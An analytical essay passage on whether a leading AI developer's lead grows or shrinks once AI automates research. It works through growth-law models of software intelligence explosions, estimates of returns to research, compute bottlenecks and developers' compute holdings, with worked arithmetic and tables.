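In Kokotajlo's car analogy, a strong wind now pushes both cars. In his example, the leader finds only a tenth of its new ideas itself, so the wind supplies 90% of its acceleration and pushes the car behind just as hard. The leader gets slightly farther ahead, but most of its lead measured in seconds disappears. Kokotajlo concluded that calendar leads shorten automatically as general progress speeds up. He thought keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year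 lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

Suppose B makes no discoveries of its own and relies entirely on public research. At ten times the old pace, A gains ten units a year, one of them private, and B gains nine. A's calendar lead falls from three years to four months within the first four months. It then grows by a little over a month each year and takes until year 27 to return to three years. If B makes discoveries of its own, A's lead recovers even more slowly or never recovers.

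The time a gap takes to grow depends on how much the leader discovers on its own and on how fast research moves overall. The table shows how long a gap of three units takes to reach 30 (own arithmetic).

| Share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself and hoards | Progress at 10 times the old pace | Progress at 100 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |

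The gap that matters is thirty units, because Kokotajlo thought that a lead worth about 30 years of technology at the old pace was probably enough to dominate. At tenfold speed, his correction seriously weakens the original argument, since a takeoff lasting a few years would end long before the gap reached that size. At a hundredfold, the correction matters much less. Kokotajlo still guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. By this calculation, his guess is plausible near the top of the range of speeds and doubtful near the bottom.

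Chips, like public research, reach both developers on the same date. "The same resources" has to mean that B reaches each level with the compute A had when it reached that level. If instead both developers install equal numbers of new chips every month, B has more compute at each level than A had there, and so passes through it faster. Suppose compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and research speed is proportional to compute. A three-month lead would shrink to about six weeks after half a year and to about 20 days after a year (own arithmetic). Growth in compute that both developers share therefore shortens a calendar lead even if neither learns from the other.

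Which case is closer to reality depends on where the acceleration comes from. If it comes from a company's own AI systems doing its research in secret, the pace depends on the developer and the calendar lead holds. If it comes from published methods, chips anyone can buy, or AI tools on sale to everyone, the pace depends on the date and the lead shrinks. Research automation inside a company resembles the first case only to the extent that its best systems stay inside the company, because selling its best coding system to the public speeds up its competitors' research as well as its own.

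### Replies to the correction

One reader of the review thought that Kokotajlo had given up too much, and that the flaw changes the time margins in the model but not the central claim that a gradual takeoff can still give one party a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen, but he thought his main argument had become nearly its opposite. He reasoned that the automatic shortening makes such an advantage less likely the more widely progress is spread, and wide spread is a large part of what "gradual" means.

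Speeding everything up tenfold shrinks a calendar lead only if ideas also travel between projects faster. In another reply, the reader suggested that they might not. Leaking and spying depend on people and institutions, which may continue at their usual speed while research accelerates. A project could then build up a much larger stock of secret ideas before any got out.

Both leads depend on whether leaks speed up along with A's research. Suppose B makes no discoveries and learns everything A knows three months later. If A's research speeds up tenfold and the delay stays the same, the calendar lead stays at three months and the research lead grows to two and a half years of work at the old pace, just as it does between identical developers. If leaks speed up tenfold too, the calendar lead falls to nine days and the research lead stays at three months of work at the old pace (own arithmetic).

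Kokotajlo said that this was what he had in mind in 2019. His example then was the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had spies inside it and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also admitted that new AI tools might make spying easier or harder, and he wasn't confident which. After the correction, he thought slow leaks would certainly help a leader, but he could not tell whether they would help enough to offset the automatic shortening. He concluded only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid growth.

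In a further reply, the reader who had raised easy early discoveries questioned whether "ahead" is a single quantity. The reader expected each capability to stall, then improve in a burst, then level off, with different projects pursuing different capabilities. One project might then lead overwhelmingly in one important field while trailing in others. Kokotajlo partly agreed. He suggested that if taking over the world requires many capabilities at once, the bursts may average out, so that every party's overall position changes smoothly. He was unsure, and said this was important to forecast.

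The reply most relevant to the correction asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than on clock time. If it does, the automatic shortening is less alarming for a leader than it sounds. In the shared case, A's calendar lead falls from three years to 0.3, but A is still three units ahead and can still do things B cannot. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". In his model, dominance depended on clock time, and the clock time needed shrank as technology sped up, which he admitted was clumsy. He thought tying dominance directly to ideas would probably be better, and historical data could support the change if they showed that the lead needed for dominance had shortened in step with the rise in the number of new ideas each year.

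The 2019 argument still fails under the new measure. A leader that is three units ahead and needs to be 30 ahead must gain another 27. Faster public research does not help it do so, because its rival receives the same ideas. The gap widens only if the leader makes discoveries and keeps them to itself, or if the rival is slower to use what both know.

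## Returns to research: when the gap widens, holds or closes

If two otherwise equal developers start three months apart and each speeds up through its own AI research, they stay three months apart, but the capability gap between them widens if progress keeps accelerating and narrows if it slows. Progress tends to speed up as better software supplies more and better AI researchers, and to slow down as the easy discoveries run out.

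### More researchers against harder ideas

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy model in which software progress slows. A fixed set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. The next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The number of researchers keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle.

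If the number of papers needed instead rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, then a little over 1.1 months, each three-quarters as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, they take no more than eight months in total. This is a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with compute held fixed. On the boundary between the two cases, the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, so every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

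The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the fizzle, the total number of papers roughly triples each time efficiency doubles, so r is about 0.63. In the explosion, r is about 1.7, and on the boundary it is 1 (own arithmetic).

Davidson and Thomas Houlden work with a more general version in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They use the growth law that is standard in this literature, which comes from the economics of innovation:

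dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of a developer's software, R is its research effort and a is a constant. Research effort combines labour with compute for experiments, as R = labour^α × compute^(1−α). Three numbers then decide how progress responds to more AI researchers:

- λ measures duplication. If it is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles progress, because people or AI systems working in parallel partly repeat each other's work.
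- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software doubles, the same effort produces a growth rate 2^β times lower.
- α measures how much research depends on labour rather than on compute for experiments.

Suppose AI does all the research and compute stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so labour is proportional to S. The law becomes

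dS/dt = c × S^(1+k), with k = λα − β

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα), because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Together these multiply it by 2^k, where k = λα − β. With compute fixed, r = λα/β, so k = λα × (1 − 1/r). k is positive when r is above 1, zero when r is 1, and negative when r is below 1.

The sign of k depends only on r, but its size also depends on λα. Eth and Davidson's toy model assumes no duplication and no need for compute for experiments, so λα is 1, and an r of 3 gives a k of 0.67. Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, so λα is 0.3, and the same r gives a k of only 0.2. At that k, software has to double five times before its pace of improvement doubles once.

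### The gap between A and B

The growth law has an exact solution, which gives the ratio of A's software to B's at any moment. If k is positive, S rises towards infinity at a finite date, t*, and its level before then is

S(t) = [k × c × (t* − t)]^(−1/k)

B's level today is A's level L months ago. Dividing one by the other cancels the constant c:

S_A / S_B = ((t* + L − t) / (t* − t))^(1/k)

If L is three months and k is 0.2, then when A is 12 months from t*, its software is about 3 times as good as B's, a ratio of (15/12)^5. With three months left the ratio is (6/3)^5, or 32, and with one month left it is 4^5, or 1,024. The ratio grows without limit as A approaches t*.

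If k is zero, software doubles at regular intervals and the ratio stays constant. If k is negative, S grows as a power of time, in proportion to (t − t₀)^(1/|k|), where t₀ is the date at which the curve would reach zero if extended backwards. The ratio is then ((t − t₀) / (t − t₀ − L))^(1/|k|), which falls towards 1 over time.

The table starts all three cases on the same day, when A's software is doubling about every 50 days. That day is 12 months before t* in the first case and 12 months after t₀ in the last. Both developers have already automated their research, and λα is 0.3 (own arithmetic).

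| A's software as a multiple of B's | r = 3 (k = 0.2) | r = 1 (k = 0) | r = 0.6 (k = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting day | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 9 months later | 32 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 11 months later | 1,024 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 years later | past t* | 3.5 | 1.3 |

On the starting day, A is furthest ahead in the case where it will lose most of its advantage. A is moving at the same speed in all three cases, but in the case where progress is slowing, it moved faster over the previous three months and so covered more ground. The size of the gap on one day is therefore weak evidence of whether the gap will grow.

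Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled about every three months. At that pace, a ratio of 32 is five doublings, or 15 months of software progress, and a ratio of 1,024 is two and a half years. The ratio of 1.3 at the end of the slowing case equals about five weeks. By then progress is slower than it was before automation, so A's research lead is shorter than its three-month calendar lead (own arithmetic).

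The formula is least reliable close to t*, where its results are largest. One month before t*, A's software would be doubling about every four days, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put the time to train a new leading model at about three months. They expect some improvements to avoid this delay, because developers can add better tools or further training to an existing model, and they think that doubling every day or so is conceivable. Eth and Davidson suggest that a developer could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. This would slow the acceleration but not necessarily stop it.

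### The ceiling on software

Software cannot improve forever on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden note, for example, that no program will ever give a basic calculator the abilities of a top human expert. This ceiling limits the size of the gap, because A's lead cannot exceed B's distance from the ceiling. It also limits how long the gap lasts.

Suppose that, in the case with k at 0.2, A reaches the ceiling one month before it would have reached t*. Its software is then 1,024 times as good as B's and stops improving, while B continues along the same path. The ratio falls to 243 after one month and 32 after two, and after three months B also reaches the ceiling, closing the gap (own arithmetic). A would have an advantage of several hundred times for only a few weeks, but in that time it could do things that B could not later undo.

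The height of the ceiling is largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and they assume that training the first AI system able to replace AI researchers will take 10^28. That makes AI about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient than people, and they widen this to a range of two to six. They add another four to ten for improvements beyond human learning. The largest of these would come from a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of data. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, and the rules for training language models suggest that a better balance would save four to five orders of magnitude of computation.

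The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate about 12, with five up to human efficiency and seven beyond it. The two estimates share an author and a method, so their agreement adds little evidence. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are much more sceptical, and doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. If they are right, the explosion would never make A's software more than about ten times as efficient as B's.

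Critics have objected to the ranges behind the higher figures. One range puts the gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm at 3 to 30 times, but no argument or known physical limit rules out 300 times or 3 million. Davidson and Houlden concede that the size of this gain is hard to know, and they call the ceiling their most uncertain input.

Progress would probably slow well before the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 3, it drops below 1 after two-thirds of the doublings, and if it starts at 1.2, after a sixth of them (own arithmetic). A slows down first, while B is still speeding up, so the gap starts to close long before A runs out of improvements.

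### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r today, even though people still do most AI research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They usually measure effort by the number of researchers in a field. The best data are for image recognition, where the computation needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's estimate that r was 1.4 in this field, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, Epoch AI's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

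These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that tools and training added after a model's main training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that gains in capability could raise it by up to another factor of two. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the evidence comes from years in which compute was growing fast. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra experiments that new chips made possible.

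It is unclear how large this correction should be. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scale to explore.

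Davidson and Houlden make the adjustments one at a time:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new hardware scales on which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find before AI automates research | 1.2 |

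The range around the final estimate of r, 1.2, runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that r exceeds 1. The result is sensitive to individual steps. The first adjustment doubles r, a compromise between factors of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and leaving the other steps unchanged lowers the final value to about 1.0 (own arithmetic), and the forecast of initial acceleration disappears.

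Eth and Davidson's range implies very different futures for A and B. In one of their examples, r is 0.7 and A's software first doubles a month after automation. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. A's lead is about fivefold when B automates its own research in month 3, and less than twofold by month 10. In the other example, r is 3 and each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. The whole series takes about 80 days, so A would reach the ceiling before B had automated its research (own arithmetic). Both examples leave out duplication and the need for compute, so they exaggerate how quickly progress would accelerate or slow.

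### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden ran a simulation many times, each time drawing different inputs from their estimated ranges. Each run starts when a developer can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. The results depend mostly on three inputs: the initial speed-up, the distance to the ceiling, and r.

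The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI systems start doing the research. Surveys of AI researchers, one with only five respondents, and a simple economic model gave estimates of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

The results are the share of runs in which a given amount of overall AI progress, at the old pace, fits into a year or into four months:

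| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

By these figures, a developer with a four-month calendar lead would at some point have a research lead of three years or more in about 40% of the runs, and of ten years or more in about 10%. Both shares would be somewhat lower for A's three-month lead, and about 60% and 20% for a one-year lead.

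The table below shows how the gap changes over time in a single run. It applies Davidson and Houlden's update rule to A, and to B three months later, with every input at its median: an initial speed-up of 8, an r of 1.2, a λα of 0.3 and a ceiling 11 years of progress away (own arithmetic).

| Months since A automated its research | A's software as a multiple of B's | Research lead in overall progress |
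|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 500 | 1.1 years |
| 6 | about 1,400 | 1.3 years |
| 12 | about 100 | 10 months |
| 24 | about 3 | 2.5 months |

A multiple of 500 means A's software is as useful as running 500 times as many copies of B's AI researchers. The gap is largest about half a year after A automates its research. Most of that gap already exists at month 3, when B automates its own research, and comes from the initial speed-up rather than later acceleration. Two years after automation, A's research lead is slightly smaller than its calendar lead.

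Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. Allowing for the time needed to train each new AI model hardly altered the results. In the other version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. They attribute the increase to this version's inputs, which include a higher starting r and a more distant ceiling.

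The simulation is less precise than it looks, because running a model thousands of times cannot improve the guesses about its inputs. Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say readers should not trust the exact numbers, but they defend the rough scale. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, though 30 times as fast would take a major change in how AI works. They also say the forecast is conservative because it holds compute fixed, when developers would probably go on adding chips.

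Davidson and Houlden's forecast is slower than Kokotajlo and Lifland's. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that it implies about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario behind *AI 2027*. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate about a 50% chance that software progress would accelerate by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. They warn that power could become concentrated in one country or even one company if the explosion is large enough for the leader to pull very far ahead.

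### Tadepalli's two conditions

The standard growth law treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

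Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, therefore divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks depend on each other, so a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest.

Progress eventually stalls unless AI both gets cheaper to run and takes on more tasks. If AI gets cheaper but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human work becomes a bottleneck. If AI can do more tasks but gets no cheaper, the developer has to spread the same computing power over more work, and the total supply of research labour barely grows. Running cost and task range each have their own returns to research, and an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. The smaller return determines how fast progress eventually accelerates or slows.

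Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns from recent data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. For efficiency, he mainly uses the fall in the computation needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, pooled with three estimates based on training. The pooled rate is 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers have grown by 0.86 a year on the same scale, or about 2.4-fold. The resulting estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

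For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, which have doubled in length about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software. He also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. This is a strong assumption, since some short tasks remain hard for AI and some long ones are easy. Under it, he calculates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the research work left to people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

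| Which returns exceed 1 | Share of Tadepalli's simulated cases |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the cases reflect only the spread of published evidence. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the cases. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The four estimates of this rate that he pools range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

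His model leaves out some of the effects that matter most to A and B. Leaving out compute for experiments probably makes an explosion look more likely. In the model, AI never takes over all the research, and an AI system with better judgment than any person counts only as more efficient, so the model cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. The data also come from different periods. Staff numbers have grown mostly since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

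The growth law still gives a rough idea of what returns of 1.07 would mean for A's three-month lead. Tadepalli's model has no compute for experiments, so α is 1, and with Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6 for λ, k is about 0.04. Software would then have to double about 25 times before its pace of improvement doubled. Suppose software doubled every three months before automation and A's initial speed-up is eightfold. With returns of exactly 1, A's software would be 256 times as good as B's from month 3 onwards. With returns of 1.07 and no ceiling, the ratio would reach about 4,000 by month 6. If the initial speed-up is only twofold, the ratio would be 4 with returns of exactly 1 and about 4.5 with returns of 1.07 (own arithmetic). When r is this close to 1, A's software lead in the first few months depends much more on how fast A starts than on whether its progress is accelerating.

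## How differences in compute lengthen or reverse a lead

So far A and B have differed only in when they started. Developers also differ in how many chips they have, which matters more once AI systems do the research. A company with human researchers can rent more chips within months but cannot hire good researchers nearly as fast, so extra chips mostly let the same people run more experiments. If its researchers are AI systems, extra chips also let it run more researchers.

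### What compute does when AI does the research

Automated researchers, their experiments and the training of new models all compete with customers for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between customers and research in 2025, counting training as research. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to training finished models, and it found the same pattern at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

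Cunningham and colleagues suggest writing effective AI labour as K × C^γ, where K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability, and γ is how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Two developers with the same model therefore have effective AI labour in proportion to their chips. A developer with fewer chips needs a better model to make up the difference.

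Davidson and Houlden's growth law gives a rough estimate of how much automation increases the effect of compute on the pace of research. With their central values, research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of compute for experiments, and the pace of progress rises with research effort to the power 0.6. If a company with human researchers doubles its compute, its research effort rises 1.41-fold and its pace 1.23-fold. If AI does the research, doubling compute also doubles labour, so research effort doubles and the pace rises 1.52-fold. Automation therefore raises the exponent that relates compute to pace from 0.3 to 0.6 (own arithmetic).

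Compute-weighted research effort puts this in a single quantity. It is the compute C that a developer devotes to improving its AI, raised to a power ε. The developer's speed is then

dx/dt = φ(x) × C^ε

where x is its capability and φ(x) is how productive AI researchers of that capability are with a given amount of compute. The exponent ε is the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute: 1% more compute makes research about ε% faster. Gan sets it at 0.5, as does *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), so that four times the compute doubles the pace. The figure is an assumption, though it is close to the 0.6 that follows from Davidson and Houlden's values.

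C excludes chips that serve customers or do safety research. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed gives half its compute to capability research and 5% to safety, and customers use the rest. A developer with fewer chips can therefore match a larger rival's C for a while by moving chips from customers to capability research, but it loses revenue.

### How unequal compute moves the calendar lead

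Suppose A needs T months for some stretch of progress, B starts on it L months after A, and B has q times A's research compute. At every level of capability B moves q^ε times as fast as A did there, so it needs T / q^ε months. When B finishes the stretch, it is behind A by

L + T × (1/q^ε − 1) months

and a negative result means that B finishes first.

In the running example, L is 3 months, so B starts at month 3. Suppose A takes 12 months and ε is 0.5. With a quarter of A's compute, B moves half as fast and needs 24 months. It finishes at month 27, 15 months after A, which is five times the original lead. With four times A's compute, B needs only six months and finishes at month 9, three months before A.

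The result depends heavily on the elasticity. In the table, 0.3 is the value for a company with human researchers under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, and 1 is the value if extra AI researchers never duplicate each other's work (own arithmetic).

| B's research compute | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of A's | 9 months behind | 15 months behind | 39 months behind |
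| Equal to A's | 3 months behind | 3 months behind | 3 months behind |
| Four times A's | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |

B can catch up with less than four times A's compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, it needs 1.78 times as much over 12 months, but only 1.19 times as much over three years (own arithmetic). A head start is a fixed number of months, while extra compute saves time throughout the work, so a head start matters less the longer the contest lasts.

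These figures hold each developer's compute constant. If both fleets grow, B again gains from reaching each level later. If compute doubles every six months, B always has a quarter of A's compute on the same date, and A still takes 12 months, B finishes about eight months behind instead of 15. With four times A's compute, B still finishes about three months ahead (own arithmetic). A developer that merely waits gains in the same way. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

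Catch-up time changes even more. In Gan's model, a follower with the leader's compute would reach a halted leader in 4.4 months, compared with 12 months for his baseline follower starting from the same lag. The baseline follower progresses mostly by copying the leader and does very little research of its own. At equal capability, its own research would move at about 13% of the leader's speed, which at an elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to having about 1/58 of the leader's compute (own arithmetic).

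Compute also affects capability directly, because a larger training run with the same software produces a better model. If A and B have identical software but A trains with four times the compute, A has four times the effective compute. At the recent rate of overall progress, about tenfold a year, that is equivalent to a lead of about seven months (own arithmetic). This advantage exists from the first day and stays constant as long as the compute ratio does, whereas the effect of faster research accumulates.

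### Whether experiments hold research back

The formula for speed assumes that a developer can turn extra AI researchers into progress. If progress depends mainly on large experiments, researchers without enough chips will spend much of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research compute and labour can replace each other, which their model represents with a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for fewer experiments without limit, but if it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

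From 2014 to 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs will raise its compute per employee by σ%. Whitfill and Wu used this relationship to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their estimate of 2.58 implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

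Another version of the estimate replaces a firm's total compute with the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of a leading model. Each such experiment needs more compute as leading models grow, so their number may be the relevant input. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

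The two estimates imply very different multipliers. If the compute for experiments stays fixed while better software lets AI labour grow, and labour and compute are weighted equally, research effort grows as follows (own arithmetic). The value 0.5 is illustrative, and 0.89 comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
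|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | none |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 16 times | about 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu treat 1 as the dividing line because, with σ below 1, a software intelligence explosion would need ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. For A and B, the values in the table matter more than whether σ is below 1. A σ of 0.89 rules out endless acceleration, but research effort could still rise 16-fold before the ceiling had much effect. Whitfill and Wu say all their robustness checks give results similar to the main ones, but this one, which changes how they calculate the price of compute, moves the first estimate to the other side of 1.

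Neither estimate is strong evidence. Firms do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending and assumed that every firm used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption only slightly weakens the first estimate if the true ratio was steady. It weakens the second more, because that estimate is about the effect of the number of near-frontier experiments each firm could run, and that number is calculated from the assumed ratio. Whitfill and Wu concede that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

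Another argument that compute is a bottleneck is that some past advances helped more as models grew. The Epoch AI newsletter describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, the transformer reached the same result with 6.3 times less compute. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a reduction of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, part of what looks like software progress came from using more compute on a few old ideas, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. But the largest runs in the experiment used about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extends the trend by five orders of magnitude.

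For *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson's team tested several algorithmic advances on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Three techniques that help at any size together cut the compute needed by about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that large models need, saved no training compute at this size. Drawing on the literature, the team estimated that the transformer gives a gain of 10- to 50-fold or more, but only at large scale. Josephson guesses that advances that help only at large scale account for about 99% of the gains so far. He notes that nearly all the examples his team found were the transformer or its derivatives, so the conclusion depends on very few cases. The study also left out training after the initial run, where much recent progress has occurred.

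Several replies argue that AI researchers could get around the bottleneck. In Forethought's paper, Eth and Davidson say that abundant AI labour could make each experiment more informative. AI researchers could remove bugs and design flaws before a run, stop it once they have the important result, and study every result in depth. They could also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as better prompts and tools for existing models. Eth and Davidson also argue that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. This does not hold in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where efficiency gains also increase the effective size of the next leading model, so the number of experiments near that size does not rise.

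Davidson replied to Josephson's team that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that software progress has not slowed even though the number of very large runs worldwide has fallen. Josephson answered that "small" now means something different. A leading company considers an experiment on dozens or hundreds of modern chips small, but that much compute would have been a vast resource a few years ago. Such an experiment may be just large enough to reveal an advance that works only at scale. His answer explains why progress continued, but it also weakens the argument that compute is a bottleneck, because if medium-sized experiments are enough, a leading company could run many of them on its existing chips.

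The Epoch AI newsletter expects compute bottlenecks to be strong but not strong enough to rule out an explosion. It puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. It adds that much recent progress probably came from better training data, to which the argument about scale may apply less well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a much tighter link between compute and progress. Its main model makes experiments the only input to software research, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Adding human researchers to the model reduces that loss only from 50% to about 45%.

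The dispute over σ affects the value of A's software more than the value of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's first model, a developer with four times the chips for both AI researchers and experiments has four times the research effort, whatever σ is. σ determines whether better software can stand in for chips. Suppose A's software runs ten times as many AI researchers per chip as B's, but B has four times as many chips. With σ at 2.58, A's research effort is 4.6 and B's is 4, so A stays slightly faster. With σ at 0.5, A's is 1.8 and B's is still 4, so B does more than twice as much research and closes in despite its worse software (own arithmetic).

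A bottleneck would also slow everyone down, which lengthens a compute-rich leader's lead in calendar time. If a stretch of research takes A 60 months instead of 12, a follower with a quarter of the compute finishes 63 months behind instead of 15, though each of those months represents less progress.

### Who has the compute

Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines these as the number of Nvidia H100 processors that could perform as many simple operations per second as a given mix of chips. Its estimates, published in September 2026, are for December 2025 and cover the five American developers that Epoch AI believes have the most compute. They include compute used for research, training and serving customers.

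| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

At an elasticity of 0.5, these differences amount to a few months a year. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute, so if both gave the same share to research, Anthropic would need about 14.5 months to do what OpenAI did in 12. If OpenAI gave half its compute to research, Anthropic could cancel the difference by giving 73% of its own (own arithmetic). The distribution of compute also changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips,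 and SpaceX, whose AI division is one of the five, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably had less than half.

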